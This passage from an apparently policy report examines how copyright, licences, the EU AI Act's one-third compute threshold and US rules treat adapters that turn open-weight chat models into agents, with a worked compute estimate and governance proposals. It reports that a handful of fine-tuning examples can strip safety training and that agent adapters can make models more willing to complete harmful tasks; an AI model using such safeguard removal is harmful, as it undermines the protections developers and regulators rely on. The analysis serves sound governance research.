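The two cases also differ on who can claim fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses. In *Galoob*, the court treated families playing at home as non-commercial users whose changes would be fair even if they created derivative works. Micro Star, which was selling the levels, lost its fair use defence. Someone who loads an adapter at home resembles the families, while a host that charges for running it is closer to Micro Star. The host would need permission from the base model's licence, which normally grants it.

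FormGen had also told players that they could share new levels only for free. The court found this limit clear and reasonable, and held that FormGen had kept the right to control the sale of new levels even though it encouraged people to make them. Meta and Google could make the same argument about their own conditions if a court decided that adapters are derivative works. The developer of an Apache-licensed base could not argue this, because that licence already permits commercial derivatives.

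### Whether a model contains copies of its training data

Two European judgments from November 2025 considered whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In the UK, the picture agency Getty Images argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, but the High Court disagreed. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article", but held that an infringing copy must contain or be a reproduction of the work. The model had been trained on copies of Getty's pictures but did not store them.

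Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It had not claimed that the model stored copies of its works. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave permission to appeal on this issue, calling it a new and important point on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

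A Munich court reached a different result in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the disputed song lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models". The court considered the details of how memorisation works irrelevant. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers preparing training material but not training itself. OpenAI decided to appeal (Preiss and Hersey, 2025, *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*).

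The same Munich court took this view again in 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also store a work imperfectly. A file can therefore be a copy even if it contains none of the original's data unchanged.

None of these courts decided whether a developer owns copyright in its model's weights. But their reasoning suggests that an adapter is not a copy of its base model, even on the stricter German view, because the Munich judges relied on people being able to extract the lyrics from the model, and nobody can extract the base model's weights from an adapter.

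However, an adapter could be a copy of its training data. At the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, a rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can store about 22 MB, enough for the lyrics of thousands of songs. Someone who publishes an adapter trained by imitation on private code or copyrighted manuals may therefore face more legal risk from the owners of that material than from the developer of the base model. Reinforcement learning carries less of this risk because it stores far less about particular texts.

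### Licence conflicts on Hugging Face

Many people who share adapters may be breaking licence terms without knowing it. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) maps how models on Hugging Face depend on one another. The site had about 1.4 million models when the paper appeared at ICML 2025. Half of the dependencies were fine-tuned versions, 33% were adapters, 10% were compressed versions and 4% were merges. These figures don't measure how many adapters break a licence.

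Duan and colleagues found that some developers in real repositories publish models under licences written for software or for free content such as text and pictures. They also found developers who misapply copyleft licences, which require derivative works to carry the same terms. Others combine models whose licences conflict, or release a new model on terms that its base doesn't allow. An earlier paper, *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (2024), suggests that so many developers choose software or free-content licences because there is no agreed practice for publishing models and the licences written for models are inflexible. Someone who reads only an Apache 2.0 label on an adapter for Llama may not realise that the base has its own conditions.

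Licence labelling errors spread because people build new models on mislabelled ones, and records of a model's origins are often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 6.38% of the applications it audited preserved any notice from the models they were linked to. The paper warns users to rely on licence files and notices instead of the label on a repository page.

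Duan and colleagues also list objections to their view. Copyright may not protect models, and terms may not bind people who never signed them. Both objections are stronger for adapters than for the other kinds of reuse in the survey. Fine-tuned, compressed and merged models all contain the base model's weights in some form, so their publishers need the developer's permission if copyright protects models, but an adapter's publisher may not need it even in that case.

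As a remedy, Duan and colleagues drafted ModelGo, a family of licences for models. Developers can pick from options such as attribution, non-commercial use, responsible use and a ban on derivatives. When the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, reviewed the drafts, the lawyer Pamela Chestek was doubtful about the copyleft option. Chestek's main concern in *Please review revised ModelGo licenses* (2025) was that tracking the obligations could easily become unmanageable for models trained on another model's outputs. Adapters would be easier to track, since each works only with a particular base model and usually names it.

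### Enforcement against anonymous publishers

A model developer with a good legal claim still has to find out whom to sue. Anyone can publish an adapter under an invented username, and the file may have spread to other sites before the developer notices. Suing is also expensive, and it's difficult to show that a free adapter cost the developer any money.

The more practical step is to ask the repository to remove the file. In the United States, websites usually comply with copyright takedown notices because doing so protects them from liability. A publisher who wants the file restored has to give a name and address, which many anonymous publishers will not do. So a takedown may succeed even when the copyright claim is doubtful. But the notice must allege infringement, and breaking a contractual promise, such as one about naming a model, isn't necessarily infringement. A developer who sends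 a notice without believing that the adapter infringes also takes a legal risk.

Google's terms for Gemma also reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". Google can restrict a model on its own servers, but weights on someone else's computer contain no program for Google to switch off. Terminating the licence is also hard to enforce, because it depends on users deleting their own copies.

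Licences work better against companies with a reputation to protect. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence that requires attribution for large-scale commercial use. When it emerged that the coding company Cursor had built on the model, questions arose about whether Cursor had met that condition. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports that Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership", and the companies seem to have settled the matter between themselves. Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, so a company can face questions about a base model's licence even if it never ran the weights itself.

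### Permissive licences and agentic use

The developers of many popular base models have no terms to enforce against agentic use. The Qwen team releases most of its models under Apache 2.0. It also has a usage policy, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that the team's model cards don't mention the policy. Apache 2.0 and MIT allow people to modify a model for any purpose, including turning a chat model into an agent, even if copyright protects the weights and every adapter is a derivative work.

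Google also released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* describes the models as built for "advanced reasoning and agentic workflows". Someone who trains an agent adapter for Gemma 4 does not have to pass on Google's restrictions, as they would with an earlier Gemma.

Even the more restrictive licences forbid harmful uses but not agent skills themselves. Meta's policy for Llama 4 prohibits connecting the model to outside tools or software designed for unlawful or harmful conduct, which implies that ordinary tools are allowed. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans using Gemma or its derivatives to carry out or assist dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. A coding adapter that also makes a model more willing to complete harmful tasks would break either rule only if its publisher had designed it for that purpose or someone used it for such a task.

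A developer could write stricter terms, such as a ban on autonomous use or on publishing adapters without a safety test. Contract law would allow this whether or not copyright protects the weights, but the terms would bind only people who accepted them. They would also discourage the reuse that leads many companies to publish weights. Google, for example, counts more than 100,000 variants of Gemma. A developer that has already released a model under Apache 2.0 could apply stricter terms only to later models, because the licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its conditions.

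## How existing rules treat a modified model

Laws on AI models, like licences, mostly apply to the model that a developer releases, although a public law can also bind people who neither accept the licence nor need its permission. The developer documents the released version, an assessor may test it, and a regulator relies on the results. This works if people use the version that the assessor tested. An adapter changes the system people run without changing the released files, so the documents can still describe the released model accurately but not the system in use.

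*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors account for modification by tampering with a model before they judge its risks. Few existing rules require them to do so.

### EU duties on the released model

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that people build with them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ operations.

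The provider is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model free of charge under a genuinely open licence is exempt from the first two duties only.

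The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations only for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An open licence does not exempt them. For many other open-weight models, EU law requires some documentation of the base model but no test of what it can do, with or without an adapter.

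These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under the guidelines, the higher figure applies. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model, but a recall would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

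If a developer publishes an agent adapter for its own model, the Commission treats this as a later stage of the same model, so the developer's existing duties cover it. A different test applies if someone else publishes the adapter. In either case, the repository that stores the file is not the provider. In the Commission's example of a model uploaded to an online repository, the provider is the company that developed and uploaded it.

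### The one-third threshold

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

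The Commission also gives a common approximation for training compute, 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A modifier who trains the same model on D_mod further tokens therefore crosses the threshold when

6 × P × D_mod > (6 × P × D_original) / 3

P cancels, leaving D_mod > D_original / 3, so the modifier has to train on about a third as much text as the original developer did, whatever the model's size. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. But developers often train small models on enormous amounts of text. An annex to the guidelines describes one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. To become its provider, a modifier would have to train it on 12 trillion more tokens, over three times the entire training set of another model in the annex.

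Many developers of open-weight models don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't find or estimate the figure, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Someone who crosses the threshold usually needs to cover only the modification in their documentation, copyright policy and data summary. But if the base model has systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

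An adapter that turns a chat model into a capable agent arguably changes the model's capabilities significantly, even if it took too little training to meet the Commission's one-third criterion. That criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat the adapter's publisher as a provider. But it tells developers in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one third. A publisher who relied on that answer would have good reason to object to a stricter reading. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

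It is also unclear how the guidelines treat a separate adapter. They count fine-tuning as one way to modify a model, but a person who publishes only an adapter does not supply the modified model, which first exists when a user loads the two files together. The Commission also does not explain whether successive changes by different people are counted together. Three companies could each in turn use a fifth of the original training compute to modify the same model, and each might remain below the threshold. The rules cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include giving them away, so they may not cover a hobbyist's adapter.

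### An estimate for Surge's adapter

A useful agent adapter can fall far below the threshold, as Surge's coding adapter shows. According to Mehta and colleagues, its training had 108 steps, each with 16 tasks and 8 attempts per task, which makes 13,824 attempts. Each attempt could use at most 262,144 tokens, including tool output, so the whole run processed at most about 3.6 billion tokens.

Generating or reading a token takes about 2 operations for each of the 32 billion parameters that Kimi K2.7 Code uses at a time, and training on it takes about 6 more. The upper limit is therefore

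13,824 × 262,144 × 32 billion × 8 ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁰ operations

For the original model, the main assumption is that Moonshot AI pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, again with 32 billion active parameters. This gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is 9.9 × 10²³, more than a thousand times Surge's maximum.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Surge's training run, upper limit before attention costs | 9.3 × 10²⁰ |
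| The same run if the true cost were ten times higher | 9.3 × 10²¹ |
| Fixed threshold for a base without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² |
| One third of Kimi K2's estimated pre-training | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| Fixed threshold for a base with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Several assumptions make Surge's figure too high. Most attempts will have ended before the token limit, and adapter training skips calculating updates for the frozen weights. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission also counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. Leaving out the compute used to generate the attempts would reduce the total to about 7 × 10²⁰. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier would have to include that compute.

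The largest part of the calculation that the estimate leaves out is attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, and in runs of over 200,000 tokens it could take more than everything else combined. The estimate also assumes that the software saves its work on earlier steps instead of rereading the whole record each time the agent acts. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, Surge would still be at about 1% of the main threshold and below the lowest fixed one.

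The figure for the original model is probably too low, because K2.7 Code is a later model than K2 and any further training by Moonshot would raise the threshold. Even if Moonshot had used only half as many tokens as assumed, Surge's maximum would still be less than 1/500 of the threshold.

The Commission's other method, useful as a check, estimates compute by multiplying the number of processors by their running time, peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Surge used 64 H200 processors, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% of peak speed, which the Commission assumes in its examples, they would have to run continuously for about a year to reach one third of the compute used to pre-train K2.

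If Surge released this adapter in the EU, it would therefore almost certainly not become a provider of a general-purpose model. Moonshot might not have to evaluate the base model for systemic risk, because K2's pre-training took an estimated total of well below 10²⁵ operations. In that case, the model rules would not require either company to test the resulting agent.

### Merges and transferred changes

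A compute threshold is harder to apply to a modification made without training, such as merging models or moving an old adapter to a new base model.

For models with systemic risk, the European Commission wants the total to include the compute used to train all the merged weights. A company that merges such a model with a version another developer has trained further, using 40% of the original compute, might therefore pass the threshold without having trained anything. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and it is unclear whether another developer's earlier training qualifies. The guidelines contain no worked example of a merge by a third party.

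This uncertainty matters little for most merges of agents, because training their weight differences also takes very little compute compared with pre-training. Three adapters that each took as much compute as Surge's would together still fall far below the one-third threshold. The same applies to agents trained on a stronger model's recorded runs, since the Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger model.

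### What a lower threshold would catch

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that the most dangerous modifications are among the cheapest. Gomes cites research in which ten adversarial examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training, and a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. These changes use far less than one third of the original compute, which Gomes calls a "regulatory blind spot".

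The criticism also applies to agent skills. Both the improvement in Surge's model and the rise in harmful completions that Hahm and colleagues measured need far less compute than the amount the Commission treats as a sign of significance.

The Commission defends its high threshold by saying that most developers should be able to build on existing models without regulatory duties, and that small companies need a criterion they can check easily. Many developers build on existing models; Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Most people who adapt a model to a language, a writing style or a company's documents pose no special risk.

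Lowering the threshold would also apply the rules to the wrong people first. To include Surge's adapter, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from a third of the original compute to about 0.03%. For one example in the annex to the guidelines, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, the new threshold would be about 5.6 billion tokens. A company that trained this model on 10 billion tokens of Estonian would become a provider, while someone who removed its safeguards with ten examples would not. No threshold would fix this, because compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

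A lower threshold would achieve little for most models. If the base model has no systemic risk, the modifier only has to document the change and the training data, which is a lighter burden than critics of a low threshold might suggest. A regulator could learn from these documents that someone had trained the model on agent tasks, which would be useful, but not whether the adapted model still refuses harmful tasks.

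The European Commission could use the reasoning behind the one-third rule to argue that providers of models with systemic risk should test them with typical agent adapters. The Commission justifies shifting safety duties to large-scale modifiers partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of at least some smaller changes, and providers must keep assessing risks throughout a model's life. The guidelines don't state this testing duty outright, and it would not cover models like Kimi K2 if they remain outside the systemic-risk group.

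Commission officials accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. They expect few modifiers to pass the one-third compute threshold now, but more to pass it as fine-tuning uses more compute, and they have kept the option of changing the approach.

### High-risk uses

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and operating safety equipment in transport. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

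CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, applies this in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) to a company that uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. In CERRE's analysis, the new purpose makes the company the provider, even if it made no technical change to the chat system. CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those who supported or contributed to the project.

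The same reasoning would cover a recruiter who loads an agent adapter with an open-weight model. The recruiter would be responsible for the complete system, including the base model, the adapter and the harness, however much compute the adapter took. This deals with the mismatch between the assessed model and the one in use, but only for the listed purposes, which don't include repairing software for an ordinary business.

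These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that adds an adapter to such a system already in use will have to ask whether this is a substantial modification. The change is compared with the system's original assessment, and one that the provider planned for in that assessment is less likely to count. CERRE gives the example of a human resources department that lowers the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. This requires no new data, code or compute, but it may count as a substantial modification because it can alter the system's risks.

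A general-purpose assistant has no such assessment to compare with. In CERRE's example, a company gives all its employees a chat system, and those who screen applicants use it to summarise CVs. It is unclear whether the company has changed the system's purpose. Agent skills make this harder to judge, because an agent connected to a company's files might start comparing candidates while carrying out a broader instruction. CERRE concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. It also warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers of high-risk ones.

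Testing each part separately may not be enough, even when each has a clear purpose. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and passes the result to other systems that advise on anaesthesia and monitor recovery. A routine improvement to the first system changes the scores the others receive, and they may perform worse even though those systems themselves are unchanged. An update to a base model could affect an adapter similarly.

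Some uses are illegal with any model. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers the kind of abuse that followed from some adapters on Civitai, and it applies regardless of how much compute anyone used.

### US federal and state measures

The federal government has focused on models before their release. A June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare describes the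 overall arrangement as licensing in practice.

This approach applies to the base model, so an adapter published six months later appears well after the 30-day testing period has ended. Government testers could use the 30 days to train a few agent adapters and see what the model becomes capable of. As of early November, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were doing this, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

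California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including their later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of one. The law therefore covers a developer's own agent training, but training a small adapter does not bring an outsider under it. Kimi K2 would probably not be covered even without an adapter, since its estimated pre-training was about 3% of the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

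An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt directly with modified copies. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become its developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the original developer a reason to test the effects of cheap modifications, but it would also have made that developer responsible for changes made by strangers.

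Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI as well as systems with listed "precursor" traits.

A rule based on traits can apply to a combination that a compute threshold misses. If the base model lacks a listed trait and an adapter supplies it, the system that runs both has the trait, even if the adapter cost only a few dollars to train. But someone has to test the combination to find out whether it has the trait, and the result may depend on the harness. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the developer released a model without the trait, the adapter's publisher released a file that does nothing by itself, and the user only loaded them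 together.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the duty follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force | The base and its developer's own later changes |
| EU one-third threshold | Non-binding guidance, in use | The modifier, after very large-scale training |
| EU high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 | The combination, in listed uses |
| EU prohibited practices | In force | The use |
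| US executive order | Voluntary framework | The base, before release |
| California frontier-model law | In force since January 2026 | The base and its developer's own substantial changes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | The combination, if it has a listed trait |

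## Other places where a rule could attach

Most current rules apply to the base model, so someone can publish an adapter that adds agent skills without taking on any new duty. Some authors would prevent this by allowing public release only for AI that works as a tool. Others would apply rules at a different point, such as when someone publishes the adapter or deploys the finished agent.

### Permitting only tools

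Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, uses "Tool AI" for systems that people can control because they lack at least one of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. The essay's *Appendixes* proposes that anyone who builds or runs a system with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even after taking reasonable care. Developers could avoid this with a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, that an agency or accredited auditor has approved. One way to qualify is to show that the system is "passive", or very limited in its ability to act without direct human involvement.

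Aguirre's definitions cover adapters. A passive system must remain passive "even under modest modification", and a system counts as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it perform tasks with many steps. A certificate would therefore cover both the base model and whatever a small adapter could add. In Aguirre's risk tiers, a model that is strong only in generality needs at most a safety case before deployment. If it is also strong in autonomy, the developer must register the training and the model must pass independent audits. A chat model that an adapter easily turns into an agent belongs in the higher tier from the start.

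Few powerful general models would count as tools. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build one that people can't easily make autonomous, and wants strong restrictions on which weights developers can publish. In a later article, *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, Aguirre (2025) adds that guardrails would be "as good as gone" once developers released AI that can do most tasks as well as a human expert.

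In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that an independent body sort AI systems into three tiers. Deliberately limited models for learning would have open weights, some research models could have them, and frontier models would not. One criterion is autonomy, scored from 0 (only answers prompts) to 4 (can acquire resources or change its own deployment). They would also test whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, but they propose no similar test for autonomy. A base model could be placed in a low tier at level 1, then reach level 3, where it acts for long periods with delegated authority, after a user added an adapter and a harness.

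Without such a test, a certificate would describe a limit that anyone can remove with a free file. This is the main argument for never counting an easily converted model as a tool. The proposed US ban on superintelligence uses similar wording. It would cover systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the bill would also require permits for work on "advanced" AI and let a federal official adjust the definition.

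But such a rule would exclude many models that people already use. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 come with agent skills, so they would not qualify as passive tools even without an adapter. Reason magazine makes a similar objection to the superintelligence bill, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls would leave people unable to inspect, adapt or control the digital services they use.

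Narrow models may be easier to certify than passive ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests training an agent on limited data for one task and restricting its actions to that field. Users of an open-weight model can remove the restrictions on actions, because these are part of the harness. Adding missing knowledge is harder, since small adapters seem mostly to strengthen abilities the base model already has.

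Rules that still allow general open-weight models could apply at four points:

| Design | What triggers it | Who has the duty | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | A plan to publish weights | The base model's developer | Tests of the base with a range of adapters |
| Publisher duties | Publishing an agentic adapter | The adapter's publisher | Tests of the adapter with a named base |
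| Deployment rules | Putting the agent to work | The person or company using it | Tests of the exact combination, including the harness |
| Host and repository duties | An upload, or first use by customers | The company storing or running the file | Records of origin, and tests of widely used or risky files |

### Testing the base model with plausible adapters

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how pre-release testing could work. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The framework is guidance rather than law, and is meant for models near the frontier.

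Tse and colleagues would judge a model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through fine-tuning. In their "green zone", the risk is acceptable for both the base model and likely modified versions, so the developer can publish the weights. In the "yellow zone", the developer limits access or widens it in stages, and in the "red zone" it holds back the release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners, then to more users through its own service, and finally as published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks.

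Assessors should not assume that a model is safe because most of its users can't train an adapter. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users from developers with one machine and LoRA tools, professional teams, and groups with resources like the original developer's. Any of the last three can publish a modified model for ordinary users to download.

An assessor also has to decide which adapters are plausible. One option is to set a budget of computing power and training examples, then record the highest score a competent team reaches within it. Suppose a model counted as a tool only if it scored below 75% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kimi K2.7 Code would meet that condition as released, with 67.4%, but not with Surge's adapter, which raised its score to 82.0%. Developers of large models could carry out this kind of test, since Surge's run took a tiny fraction of the computing power that pre-training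 needs.

An alternative that takes less work is to leave a safety margin, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls a "buffer". To allow for a gain as large as Surge's, the base model would have to score below about 60%. But the margin is reliable only if the estimate of what an adapter can add is reliable, and Surge's adapter added between 4.7 and 20 points, depending on the benchmark.

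Pre-release testing can miss the effects of adapters that people make later with better data or methods, and by then nobody can recall the weights. Developers could try to make their models resist modification, but Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. They report that leaving whole scientific fields out of the training data gives more durable protection than filtering out simple tendencies such as toxicity. Agent skills could weaken even this protection because, as Tse and colleagues note, a model with search or other tools can use dangerous information that it never learned.

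Strict tests could also block a release for little benefit if people can already download an equally capable agent. Tse and colleagues would therefore measure how much risk a new release adds beyond that of agents already available. They also warn that small increases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

### Duties on adapter publishers

Williams and colleagues examine whether the law should impose duties directly on "downstream developers", meaning anyone who modifies another developer's model. These developers can undo safeguards that the original developer added to comply with the law. Direct duties would let a regulator act against them, and well-meaning publishers would know what they must do. Modifications can also have large effects for their cost. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the improvements studied raised benchmark scores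 more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The main argument against direct duties is that they would affect so many people. Hugging Face already hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them modified versions of others. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies, and a regulator could not check everyone. Some publishers would also know too little about the base model to test their changes well.

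Williams and colleagues therefore recommend voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers first, with duties on modifiers only if modified models continue to cause enough harm. The duties would apply only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier has either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or has another reason to believe that the risk may now be unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of computing power. The modifier would then have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or under control.

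Many agentic adapters could escape this test. The agents that Hahm and colleagues trained became more willing to do harmful tasks after learning only harmless ones, so publishers of similar adapters might not know that the safeguards had weakened. Williams and colleagues suggest that a compute criterion might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that would be more than a thousand times Surge's maximum. A large gain in capability is the most likely trigger, but a publisher who never tests the model has less reason to believe there is a problem. The rule would need to require some basic testing, because otherwise it would reward publishers for not testing.

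Aviation rules are one model for such a requirement. In the United States and the EU, a company that designs a new wingtip for a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate showing that the whole aircraft is still safe with it. Regulators scrutinize minor changes less. Adapter publishers could similarly test each adapter with a specific version of the base model. However, a user can load an uncertified adapter without anyone knowing, whereas commercial operators can't use an uncertified aircraft.

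Williams and colleagues also count scaffolding, another name for harness software, as a modification. A rule that covered only weights would miss harnesses and text skill packages. But if the rule included them, someone could become a regulated developer by sharing a page of instructions for an agent.

### Rules for the agent in use

Deployment rules avoid this difficulty because they cover the whole agent, wherever its skills came from. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on how much agency a system may have. A system that exceeded the ceiling because of an adapter would be illegal, however little the adapter cost to train.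 But regulators would need a reliable way to measure agency, and the same model can behave quite differently in different harnesses.

Some people would regulate only harmful or high-risk uses. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) supports rules for high-risk applications and warns that safety rules which centralise power could do more harm than good. It argues that open development lets more people help find and counter threats. Under such a rule, someone who used an agent to tidy a spreadsheet would not need a safety test, and a fraudster would face the same penalty whichever model they used.

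This approach works best against deliberate misuse by people whom the authorities can identify. It is weaker against accidents, because an agent can do harm during a legitimate task, as when a model guessed a patient's dose in Plaut's experiment. If the rules cover only certain fields, a general-purpose agent may end up working in one of them without its user planning it.

Frequent changes are a problem for any deployment rule. Companies often alter an agent's prompts, tools and permissions. Few would comply with a rule that required a new test after every change, but without any retesting, the agent in use could soon differ from the one that was tested. The rule could require a new test only for major changes, as in aviation, but its definition of a major change would have to cover more than the weights. For example, giving an agent access to a company's bank account is a major change even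 if the model stays the same.

### Duties on hosts and repositories

Regulators could also place duties on the companies that store or run adapters. There are far fewer of these companies than there are publishers and users. Tse and colleagues think that after a release, access controls would mainly have to come from distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models. Williams and colleagues describe two EU rules that regulators could copy. One requires food businesses to record where each product came from and whom they supplied, and the other requires sellers of chemicals that can be used in explosives to check buyers and report suspicious purchases. Similarly, a repository could record an adapter's publisher, base model and later versions, and a host could verify customers who want to run powerful agents.

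Repositories could also require better documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but only 75.2% included safety-specific fields and 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. More popular models were no better documented. The paper proposes adding a "safety card" that would list the models that influenced the one being documented (including any that supplied training data), explain where its safety behaviour came from and report specific safety tests.

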